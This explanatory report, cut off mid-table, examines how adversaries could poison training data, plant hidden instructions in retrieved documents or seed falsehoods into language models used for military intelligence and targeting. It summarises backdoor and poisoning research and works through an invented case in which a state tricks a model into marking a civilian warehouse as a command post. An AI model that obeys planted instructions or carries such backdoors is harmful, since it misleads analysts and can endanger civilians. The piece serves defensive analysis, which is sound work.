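# Data poisoning and planted content in military intelligence systems that use language models

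## Where do language models enter military intelligence, and where can an adversary's text get in?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue text, summarise it and answer questions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Armed forces now use language models in intelligence work. The United States relies on commercial models for this, which are general-purpose products that companies built for the public and adapted for military customers. The models are useful because an intelligence staff receives far more material than its analysts can read, and a model can summarise in seconds what would take a person a day. Some of that material is secret, and the rest is open-source intelligence, which comes from news, social media, maps, commercial satellite images and other public material. Anyone,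 including the enemy, can add to public material.

Language models give adversaries new ways to deceive military intelligence. An adversary can plant text in the data a company uses to train a model, or in the documents the model reads while answering a question. A successful attack puts a false statement in an intelligence report and, at worst, the wrong building on a list of targets.

### How a model is built and how it reads

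Building a language model begins with pretraining, for which a company gathers a very large collection of text, much of it copied automatically from the web. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of commercial models, describes the training data as a mix of public and private material. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log *p* over the whole collection. Nobody reads the collection in full. What the model learns about a subject depends on the pages that mention it. A capital city appears on millions of pages, while a warehouse in a small town appears on perhaps a dozen.

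After pretraining, a model can continue any text plausibly, but it is of little use to an analyst because it may continue a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, a second, smaller round of training on chosen examples and human ratings of answers, turns the model into an assistant that follows requests. A contractor or an armed force can fine-tune it again on its own documents. The company then freezes the parameters and deploys the model on servers, which for classified work are inside a closed government network. Cutting the network off from the internet keeps out new web pages but does not remove what the model learned from old ones.

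The model's frozen parameters contain nothing about yesterday's fighting, so engineers add retrieval, which is software that fetches documents when an analyst asks a question and gives them to the model. In a common design, the software splits each stored document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its subject matter. It converts the question in the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into one block of text with the question and the operator's standing instructions. The model receives the instructions and the evidence as one sequence of tokens and generates its answer by continuing that sequence. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to follow the operator's instructions than instructions written by someone else, but this is a learned tendency and can fail.

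### From a web page to a proposed target

Suppose a resident of a town in a war zone complains on a local message board that army lorries have blocked the road to a quarry for three nights. The complaint is true. Software run by an intelligence agency, or by a firm that sells data to one, copies the post along with its date and web address. This collection step is the widest opening for an outsider, because anyone with an account can write a post, a reply or a photo caption. The software may also copy text that no human sees, such as white letters on a white background. A sham news site can repeat the claim, so that one source looks like several.

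The post then stays in a data store until an analyst asks about military activity near the town. Retrieval selects passages by their similarity to the question, so an adversary who can guess the questions can word a page to match them. The model then reads the retrieved passages and writes a line such as "residents report military vehicles near the quarry". A command hidden in a retrieved page takes effect at this step. So does any distortion from the model's training, even if every retrieved page is genuine.

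The analyst puts the line in a report, whether or not they have checked it, and the report goes into an archive. If the language model can retrieve text from that archive, the resident's complaint can reappear a month later as the agency's own finding. By then its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it, may be gone.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* draws on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* to describe how a site becomes a target at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff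 issue orders to aircraft. The quarry would enter the process when the intelligence directorate builds its database. After that, staff work with coordinates and a label, and few have a reason to look up a message board.

Outside text can enter the system again after a strike, if the people who assess the damage consult public reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that the American system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A false claim that a site survived could therefore put it back on a list. Planted material can also protect a real target, for example by making a command post look like a clinic.

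Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a similar scenario, in which software combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. Like the quarry example, the scenario is an illustration, but it shows that a few posts from the open web can change how an ambiguous image is interpreted, even if little else in the target file comes from there. Military writers call the full sequence, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", a kill chain. Improving any step of it has usually taken experienced analysts or engineers, according to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, and experienced analysts are also the people most likely to notice that a web page looks odd.

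### Three routes for an adversary

Training-data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from in order to change its later behaviour. The adversary publishes text where AI companies' web crawlers will copy it, or tampers with a smaller set of fine-tuning examples. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the result as subtly incorrect behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. The most troubling form is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass its tests and then, in their example, turn against allied forces once the trigger occurs. Even though training ran as its engineers intended, a poisoned model can give a wrong answer from accurate documents, in which case an analyst who checks every fetched page will find no errors in them.

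A planted instruction is text hidden in a document that a model may follow as a command. Engineers call this technique indirect prompt injection. For example, someone could add a line at the foot of a local news page telling any language model to leave the quarry out of its summary. Here too the model malfunctions, because it follows an instruction in a page that the operator only wanted summarised. The model's parameters are intact, though, so removing the page removes the fault. A human reader who saw the line would not obey it, and would learn that somebody was trying to interfere.

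A planted falsehood is a false or doctored document, such as a forged eyewitness report or an altered entry on a public map, that misleads by its content and contains no command. Even a flawless model would repeat the falsehood when asked to summarise the document. People fall for forgeries too, but a person may become suspicious after noticing something that the text given to the model doesn't show, such as that the witness's online account is a week old or that the newspaper has no address.

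The difference affects who can fix the problem. A company can try to train its model to ignore stray commands, and it can screen its training data. But even better training and screening wouldn't reveal that the eyewitness in a well-written account never existed, so someone has to check whether the claim is true. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use slightly different categories, grouping misleading inputs of every kind, including false sensor signals, under "adversarial manipulation". They note that the technical failures on their list come from experiments with advanced models and could plausibly occur in military systems.

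The same forged web article may reach an analyst through retrieval tonight and enter the training data of several companies' models next year. Tampering with one company's fine-tuning data no longer helps an adversary once the customer switches to another company, as the Pentagon did in 2026, but a false page in a document store misleads whichever model reads it.

### What armed forces use

The most fully described system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to drone footage. As of September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel used it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage, according to Defense One. American forces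 relied on it in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during that campaign, but accounts differ on what it did. Defense One calls it an add-on to Maven, whose parts for combining data and assessing damage are older than any language model. On this account, Claude helped coordinate the other modules and made them easier to operate, but did not recommend targets directly. Klare goes further, writing that after Maven merged with Claude in late 2024, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a combined system can produce a list while the language model only passes on the request. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But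 How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. In a story included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026), Reuters had one source for Claude's use in the attack and could not determine what the tools had done.

An Anthropic official told Defense One (2026) that the company's chief worry was that it had never validated the model for compiling target lists, and that it had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. The record shows that a commercial language model was used inside a targeting system in wartime, but not that any sentence the model wrote put a particular site on a list.

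*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, denied that AI picks the targets. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar was talking about planning, and other staff may verify targets at another time, but a planner working at that pace has no time to check who wrote a source document.

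Defense One reports that Maven cross-references open and classified sources to identify potential targets, and suggests that the open sources might include social media with hints about enemy movements. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, lists social media and data brokers among Maven's sources. These accounts don't show that the language model itself reads web text inside Maven. That is a reasonable assumption, and planted instructions are a danger in Maven only if it is true. Planted falsehoods can enter through any module that handles public data, not only the language model. Neglect can do similar damage without an adversary, as out-of-date records apparently did before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

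The models in Maven have since changed. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Michael mentioned Maven users' experience with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build an application choose its model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an adversary could test planted text against a copy before publishing it.

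GenAI.mil is a separate and much more ordinary tool, a portal where military and civilian staff can chat with commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its model would join, and ChatGPT Mil and Grok went live at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. The portal had almost 1.7 million users in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon says ChatGPT Mil helps with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

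The use of GenAI.mil for intelligence work is therefore an inference. It is plausible because open-source material is mostly unclassified and staff are under some pressure to use the portal. One official told Vincent of refusing to look at any product that had not been through AI at least once. Another complained that the portal could not be connected to an email inbox. This restriction has a small security benefit, since an outsider's message cannot reach the model until someone pastes it in.

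The clearest published evidence of a language model writing intelligence reports from open sources comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), an account of abuses the company had stopped. It describes a user in China, a self-declared defence intelligence writer with a team of three, who used Claude to gather public information on foreign microwave weapons from more than a dozen open and commercial databases. The user also had Claude draft briefings for senior Communist Party, military or state security leaders. One report ran to 23 pages. The user ranked public sources by credibility, a sensible precaution against planted falsehoods. Anthropic also describes surveillance software for a state intelligence service, covering Mali's mobile networks, in which a language model writes a dossier on any phone number. The software uses call records and intercepted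 messages. Secret collection offers limited protection against planted text, because the sender of an intercepted message may have expected it to be intercepted.

The widely known account of Iran's case is slightly exaggerated. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, write that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases, citing Anthropic's September report. IANS (2026) also refers to bases in its headline, *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*. Anthropic itself refers to US naval forces in the region, not bases, and to an actor with links to Iran, which is a weaker claim than attribution to the Iranian armed forces. The actor used Claude to build software that tracked naval positions, and compiled "targeting handbooks" from the results. The handbooks contained names of personnel taken from captions on public military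 photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. IANS reported that it was unclear whether any Iranian operation used the product.

The handbooks' naval tracking used only open sources, which makes this the best-documented case of a language model helping to turn public material into proposed targets. It also shows that the weakness extends beyond the Pentagon. The US Navy writes the photo captions and its ships transmit the identifiers, so it could have falsified either. Bresnick and Probasco add that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions, though such systems may not include a language model.

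### The warehouse case

In this invented case, State A and State B are at war. A grocery wholesaler employs about forty people in a warehouse at the edge of a town that B holds. Its lorries move at night to avoid shelling, and it has a generator and a radio mast for reaching its drivers. B's brigade command post is in a basement four kilometres away. B's intelligence service wants A to believe that the post is in the warehouse, because a strike there would spare the brigade and leave A to account for the civilian deaths.

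A's analysts use a commercial model that retrieves documents from a store of satellite reports, intercepts and copies of local websites. An analyst asks where the brigade has its command post, and the model's summary gives the warehouse as the location. The analyst looks at a satellite image, sees lorries, a generator and a mast, and enters the building in the target database as a probable command post. The building is not on a no-strike list. A specialist assigns a missile, a lawyer reviews the file, a commander approves it, and the strike kills nineteen workers. A's store already contained the wholesaler's website, which listed delivery times for shops and school kitchens.

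B could have caused the false summary by any of the three routes. With planted falsehoods, B's officers pose online as residents who have seen staff cars at the warehouse, relabel the building on a public map, and run a sham local news site that repeats the story. The model then summarises what it reads. With a planted instruction, B hides a line in a page about the town's road closures that tells any language model to report the warehouse as brigade headquarters and leave out the grocery business. With training-data poisoning, B starts seeding the web more than a year earlier with pages that tie the wholesaler's name to the brigade. On the day of the question, A's store holds no false document about the building, but the model, trained on those pages, describes the delivery times as cover.

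## How can an adversary change a model through its training data?

To poison a model, an adversary has to get enough text into its training data to change the model. An experiment published in October 2025 suggested that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, however much other data there is. Until recently, most researchers assumed that an adversary would need to supply a certain share of the data, which would have put the largest models out of an outsider's reach. There is less evidence that poisoning can plant a false belief or a bias that survives the rest of training, which is what an intelligence service would want most.

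### How a few documents change a large model

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, one batch of text at a time, and unfamiliar text changes them more than text the model already predicts well. The model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token that comes next had probability *p*, the step pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.01 when the probability is 99% and 0.999 when it is 0.1%, so the push is about a hundred times as strong for the less likely token.

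A single odd document usually has little lasting effect on a model, because later training steps move the same parameters in other directions. But if 250 documents follow the same rare phrase with the same kind of text, their effects add up, and almost nothing counteracts them because no other document contains the phrase. Millions of true pages contradict a false claim about a capital city, but very few contradict one about a small-town warehouse, and none contradict one about an invented word.

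A backdoor stays inactive without its trigger for much the same reason. Nearly all the training text lacks the trigger, and that text trains the model towards normal output. The model learns a behaviour that depends on the trigger, so it can pass its tests.

### Getting text into the training data

Researchers wrote hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do before anyone looked closely at how an outsider could get it into a large dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways to do this. Both exploit the time between someone checking a page and someone copying it.

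One method is to change content after a dataset's makers have indexed it. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Each user downloads the images later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys them decides what the user receives from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

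The other depends on timing, and it reaches language models directly. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and offers them snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. At the time, its software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page ten minutes later. The researchers estimated that an adversary could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia had not blocked or limited any of the edits. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. This matters in a war zone because the articles about small towns may be in a language with few volunteer editors.

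Both routes have partial remedies. Six of the image collections began publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the fingerprint. Of the 2.9 million images in one 2018 collection that were still online five years later, only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding back each snapshot for about a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the lapsed-domain trick and found none, but this was before the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites drew researchers' attention.

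Wikipedia makes up only a tiny part of a modern training set. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let strangers write on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in the final data. They worked on copies of real pages, to avoid posting anything on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove junk:

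0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an adversary who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try to plant comments on about 190,000 pages, which would be feasible with a program but a lot of work by hand. The estimate rests on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. A page with one planted comment may also have less effect than a wholly poisoned document, since the comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the documents behind the 250 figure were many times longer.

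### The 250-document experiment

That figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

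Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a made-up keyword and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish after the keyword and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured it using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability assigned to each token. Perplexity is high when the text looks random. They ran each model on 300 passages with and without the keyword. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

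With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they were no better protected and, if anything, were more vulnerable. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the rise at 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest.

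The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens:

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × 13,000,000,000) = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same calculation for the other model sizes shows how far the poisoned share of the training data fell while the attack still worked. The last column gives the number of documents an adversary would have needed if success had depended on poisoning the same share as for the smallest model.

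| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

To check that gibberish was not a special case, the researchers trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on predicted success, and their share hardly mattered. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the pattern to learn it, which is consistent with many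 small updates adding up.

The researchers then continued training on clean text alone. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop took several times as much clean text as the last. Shortly after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but clean training soon stopped this. Poison introduced early may therefore be a little weaker by the end of training, but it is also harder to trigger by accident.

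### Why the number matters more than the share

Earlier studies measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, tested backdoors with up to 0.1% of the data poisoned. For the 13-billion-parameter model above, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, and for a hypothetical commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would be about six million documents. Only a very large operation could publish that much without anyone noticing. A small team could write 250 documents in a week, and it has more places to put them as datasets grow.

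In its own account of the study, Anthropic plays down the findings' value to attackers. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting any page into the training data, and that someone who can guarantee one page can simply make that page longer. It adds that defenders can inspect the data and the finished model after the poison is in place. This argument is persuasive for a lone prankster but weaker for a state that can buy access to the data by running hundreds of websites for years.

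The share still matters to an adversary who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share *ε* rose. The damage followed a power law, roughly *C* × *ε*ᵃ. A simple argument gives an exponent of 2, because a small change to a model near its best setting does almost no harm. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attributed to rare examples that carry much of the useful information. Under any such law, a share of 0.00016% barely affects general quality, so a backdoor can work perfectly in a model whose overall scores look normal.

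### Bigger models, harder behaviours and later training

Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with the commercial models that armed forces buy, and Souly and colleagues did not claim that 250 documents would be enough to poison those. A backdoor that produces gibberish could make a summary useless whenever a fetched page contained the trigger, but the analyst would notice at once. The study didn't test whether poisoning could make a model repeat false claims, or change one fact in an otherwise sensible report when triggered. Its main experiment also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

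In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an assistant that operates a computer. They did this in three rounds: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

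The backdoor survived all three. Its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended output, rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. These rates are higher than they would be for single attempts, because each trial gave the model 32 attempts and counted as a success if any of them produced a malicious command. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

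In these trials, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. An adversary targeting an intelligence system could therefore choose a trigger that the victim types anyway. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in the input, the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time in the largest model. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded 92.7% of the time in that model when the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, but only 3.2% when they imitated a conversation. The researchers' explanation is that clean fine-tuning overwrites a copied way of responding but contains nothing that would correct a belief.

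They also tried much less poison in a single run with the rare trigger. The 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the data, left a backdoor that worked on 1.4% of prompts. They contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Hu and colleagues used a different trigger and measured its effect after the clean training. Even so, the gap suggests that 250 documents is a minimum for a very simple behaviour and that other behaviours can require more.

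Other work on later training has had mixed results. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply weakened the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and similar training almost removed it from the open model. But this training directly targeted the unwanted behaviour, which a real defender would have to guess. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into a model from the Claude family. According to the evidence review in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), those backdoors persisted through fine-tuning, feedback training and even training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that a gibberish backdoor survived later training when only 0.001% of pre-training tokens were poisoned, whereas backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers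 mostly did not. Safety training directly targets harmful answers but does little to address gibberish. On this evidence, later training removes the behaviours it happens to target, which seldom include those set off by a trigger nobody knows about.

### False beliefs without a trigger

A state that wants to mislead analysts may want to bias the model's answers slightly, without a trigger, for every user and every question about a subject. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* showed that this was possible for simple comparisons, such as which of two products is better, and that the bias remained after the models were trained as assistants.

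Graf and colleagues repeated the idea with planted comments that favoured, for instance, Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted name in 71.5% of comparisons when 0.1% of its training tokens were poisoned, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6, and it shrank more in large models than in small ones. When the planted text was plain prose without question-and-answer labels, the gap in the largest model disappeared.

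This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor grew stronger with size. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning keeps adjusting an untriggered preference, which shows up in everyday answers, but leaves a triggered behaviour alone because clean examples don't contain the trigger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Broad dispositions may also last better than narrow ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the training text described AI systems, then gave every model identical fine-tuning on more than two million conversations. Models trained on favourable descriptions of AI still behaved better after fine-tuning than the comparison models.

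To change what a model says about a particular thing, an adversary may need to falsify much of the training text about it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on plausible false statements and flipped more than 55% of answers from right to wrong, without lowering general performance. This required poisoning ratios of 50 to 100%. An outsider could easily write half of the pages that mention one warehouse, though not half of the web.

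For intelligence work, the most useful experiments test whether a false belief changes a model's decisions as well as its answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100% of the time. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 3 to 21% of the time, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. A planted falsehood can therefore dominate direct answers but have only a modest effect on a decision that uses it indirectly. Conversely, some models that gave the right capital when asked had still moved far enough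 towards the false one to change the picks.

In the same study, researchers trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the posts, police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. When the researchers asked for accounts of the fires, 15 of the model's 36 answers contained the false claim about arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 from a model that had not been trained on the posts. The rate was highest for requests for a public briefing, where seven of nine answers contained the claim. Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183. The others gave different figures, such as 13 or 133, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false answers. In a further test, the model still learned the false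 story when the phrase "arrests for arson" appeared with the correct count of 24.

The poisoned material here was only 100 short passages, but it made up 1.76% of a small final round of training, roughly 11,000 times the share in the 250-document experiment, and no later training diluted it. The bushfire result is therefore better evidence about poisoned fine-tuning than about a few poisoned pages in a huge web crawl.

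Correcting a planted belief can be harder than planting it. Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until they gave the right answer at least 96% of the time. In one version of the experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the retrained models then picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same retraining picked it 88.4% of the time. Someone posting on the open web can only add false statements alongside true ones, and in that case the retrained models still picked the right card 82.7% of the time.

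### Fine-tuning and human feedback

An adversary with access to the later rounds of training needs much less material. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A hundredfold increase in the data would require only three or four more poisoned examples, according to the curve they fitted to these results, though they warn that other curves would fit too. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to teach it to switch languages at every dataset size they tested.

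Enough clean fine-tuning removed nearly all of the attack's effect when all the poisoned examples came first in training, but the attack usually worked when at least 100 of them came last. This is a problem for a military customer, because the last round of training is often its own. For example, a contractor may fine-tune a commercial model on an archive of old intelligence reports, some of which may repeat forged posts that nobody caught at the time.

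Few outsiders can reach this data, compared with the number who can post on the open web. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often collect it through external contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied the practicalities less. They also describe earlier work by Wan and colleagues (2023), who needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to bias an older model into treating a chosen name or phrase as negative.

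An adversary can also corrupt the human feedback used to train a model. Companies ask people to compare a model's answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model guides the assistant's training. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied backdoors planted through these ratings. A dishonest rater can plant one by consistently preferring the wrong answer when the trigger is present, without writing anything false. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that training on human feedback is both a defence and a target, and that even well-meant fine-tuning for a specialist job can weaken a model's safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* cites evidence that 10 hostile examples can be enough to undo it.

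Training a poisoned model further on clean data, or mixing more clean data in with the poison, does not reliably remove the poison's effect. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers planted poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning in a 3-billion-parameter model, then trained it on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack still worked more than half the time, and the model had become worse at its intended task. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. One of its experiments used 17 training sets of 970 examples each, with the number of examples showing cheating on a graded task ranging from 0 to 970.

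### What State B would plant

In the warehouse case, B's officers would find it easier to tie the grocery wholesaler's name to the brigade because there are few genuine pages about the business. Almost everything else about the plan is difficult. They would have to choose the building more than a year ahead, before anyone knows where the brigade's command post will be. They cannot know which pages will survive the filters or which company's model A will be using by then. Two hundred and fifty pages about the military links of a small grocery business would also look odd to anyone who searched for its name. And if the plan worked, the model's answer might reveal the false link to the first analyst who asked what the building was.

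B would do better to build a good reputation for its sham local news site. Suppose its officers run the site for two years and fill it mostly with accurate reports on road closures, football and the price of flour. Elsewhere they post pages that call the site the most dependable paper in the district, quote it and thank it for corrections. None of these pages mentions the brigade or the warehouse, so a filter that looks for false military claims would miss them. A model that learns this reputation from its training data may favour the site whenever sources conflict. B can then wait until the week of the strike to choose the building. It publishes one story about staff cars at the warehouse, A's software retrieves the story along with the wholesaler's delivery times, and the model gives more weight to the story.

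The experiments support only parts of this plan. They show that planted text can make a model prefer one name to another, that a model can retain a story after losing its details, and that broad attitudes can survive fine-tuning. None of them tested trust in a news source. The closest comparison is the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, which shrank to two or three points in an assistant. An effect that small would matter only when the other evidence was evenly balanced. A backdoor could have a stronger effect. The brigade's name would make a natural trigger, since an analyst looking for its command post has to type it, but B would probably need far more than 250 documents to make the name trigger anything subtler than gibberish.

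Because A uses a commercial model, B's officers can also test their work by opening an account with the same company and asking the public version how reliable the news site is. The military version may have had extra fine-tuning, but it probably shares the same pretraining. If the public version shows no knowledge of the site, they can keep writing articles for the site until the company releases its next model.

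## How can planted documents mislead a model as it reads?

An adversary can plant documents for a model already in use to retrieve, without changing the model or waiting for its next version. These documents can contain falsehoods or instructions. Planted instructions have become much less effective as models have improved. In tests published in 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 followed them in fewer than 4% of single attempts. When GPT-5.6 and Opus 5's predecessor came across planted falsehoods, they were misled in roughly 30 to 50% of cases.

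### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

Retrieval compares the list of numbers that represents the question, called a vector, with the vector of each stored passage. The software often scores a passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ

Here the *q*s are the question's numbers and the *t*s are the passage's. The software fetches the passages with the highest scores, often five or ten.

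Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has a plain meaning. An invented, simpler vector for the warehouse case might have three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns military units, the town and the food trade. The question "Where is the brigade's command post?" might become (0.9, 0.4, 0.0).

| Passage in A's store | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forged post about staff cars at the warehouse | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.92 |
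| Genuine intercept that mentions the brigade | (0.7, 0.3, 0.0) | 0.75 |
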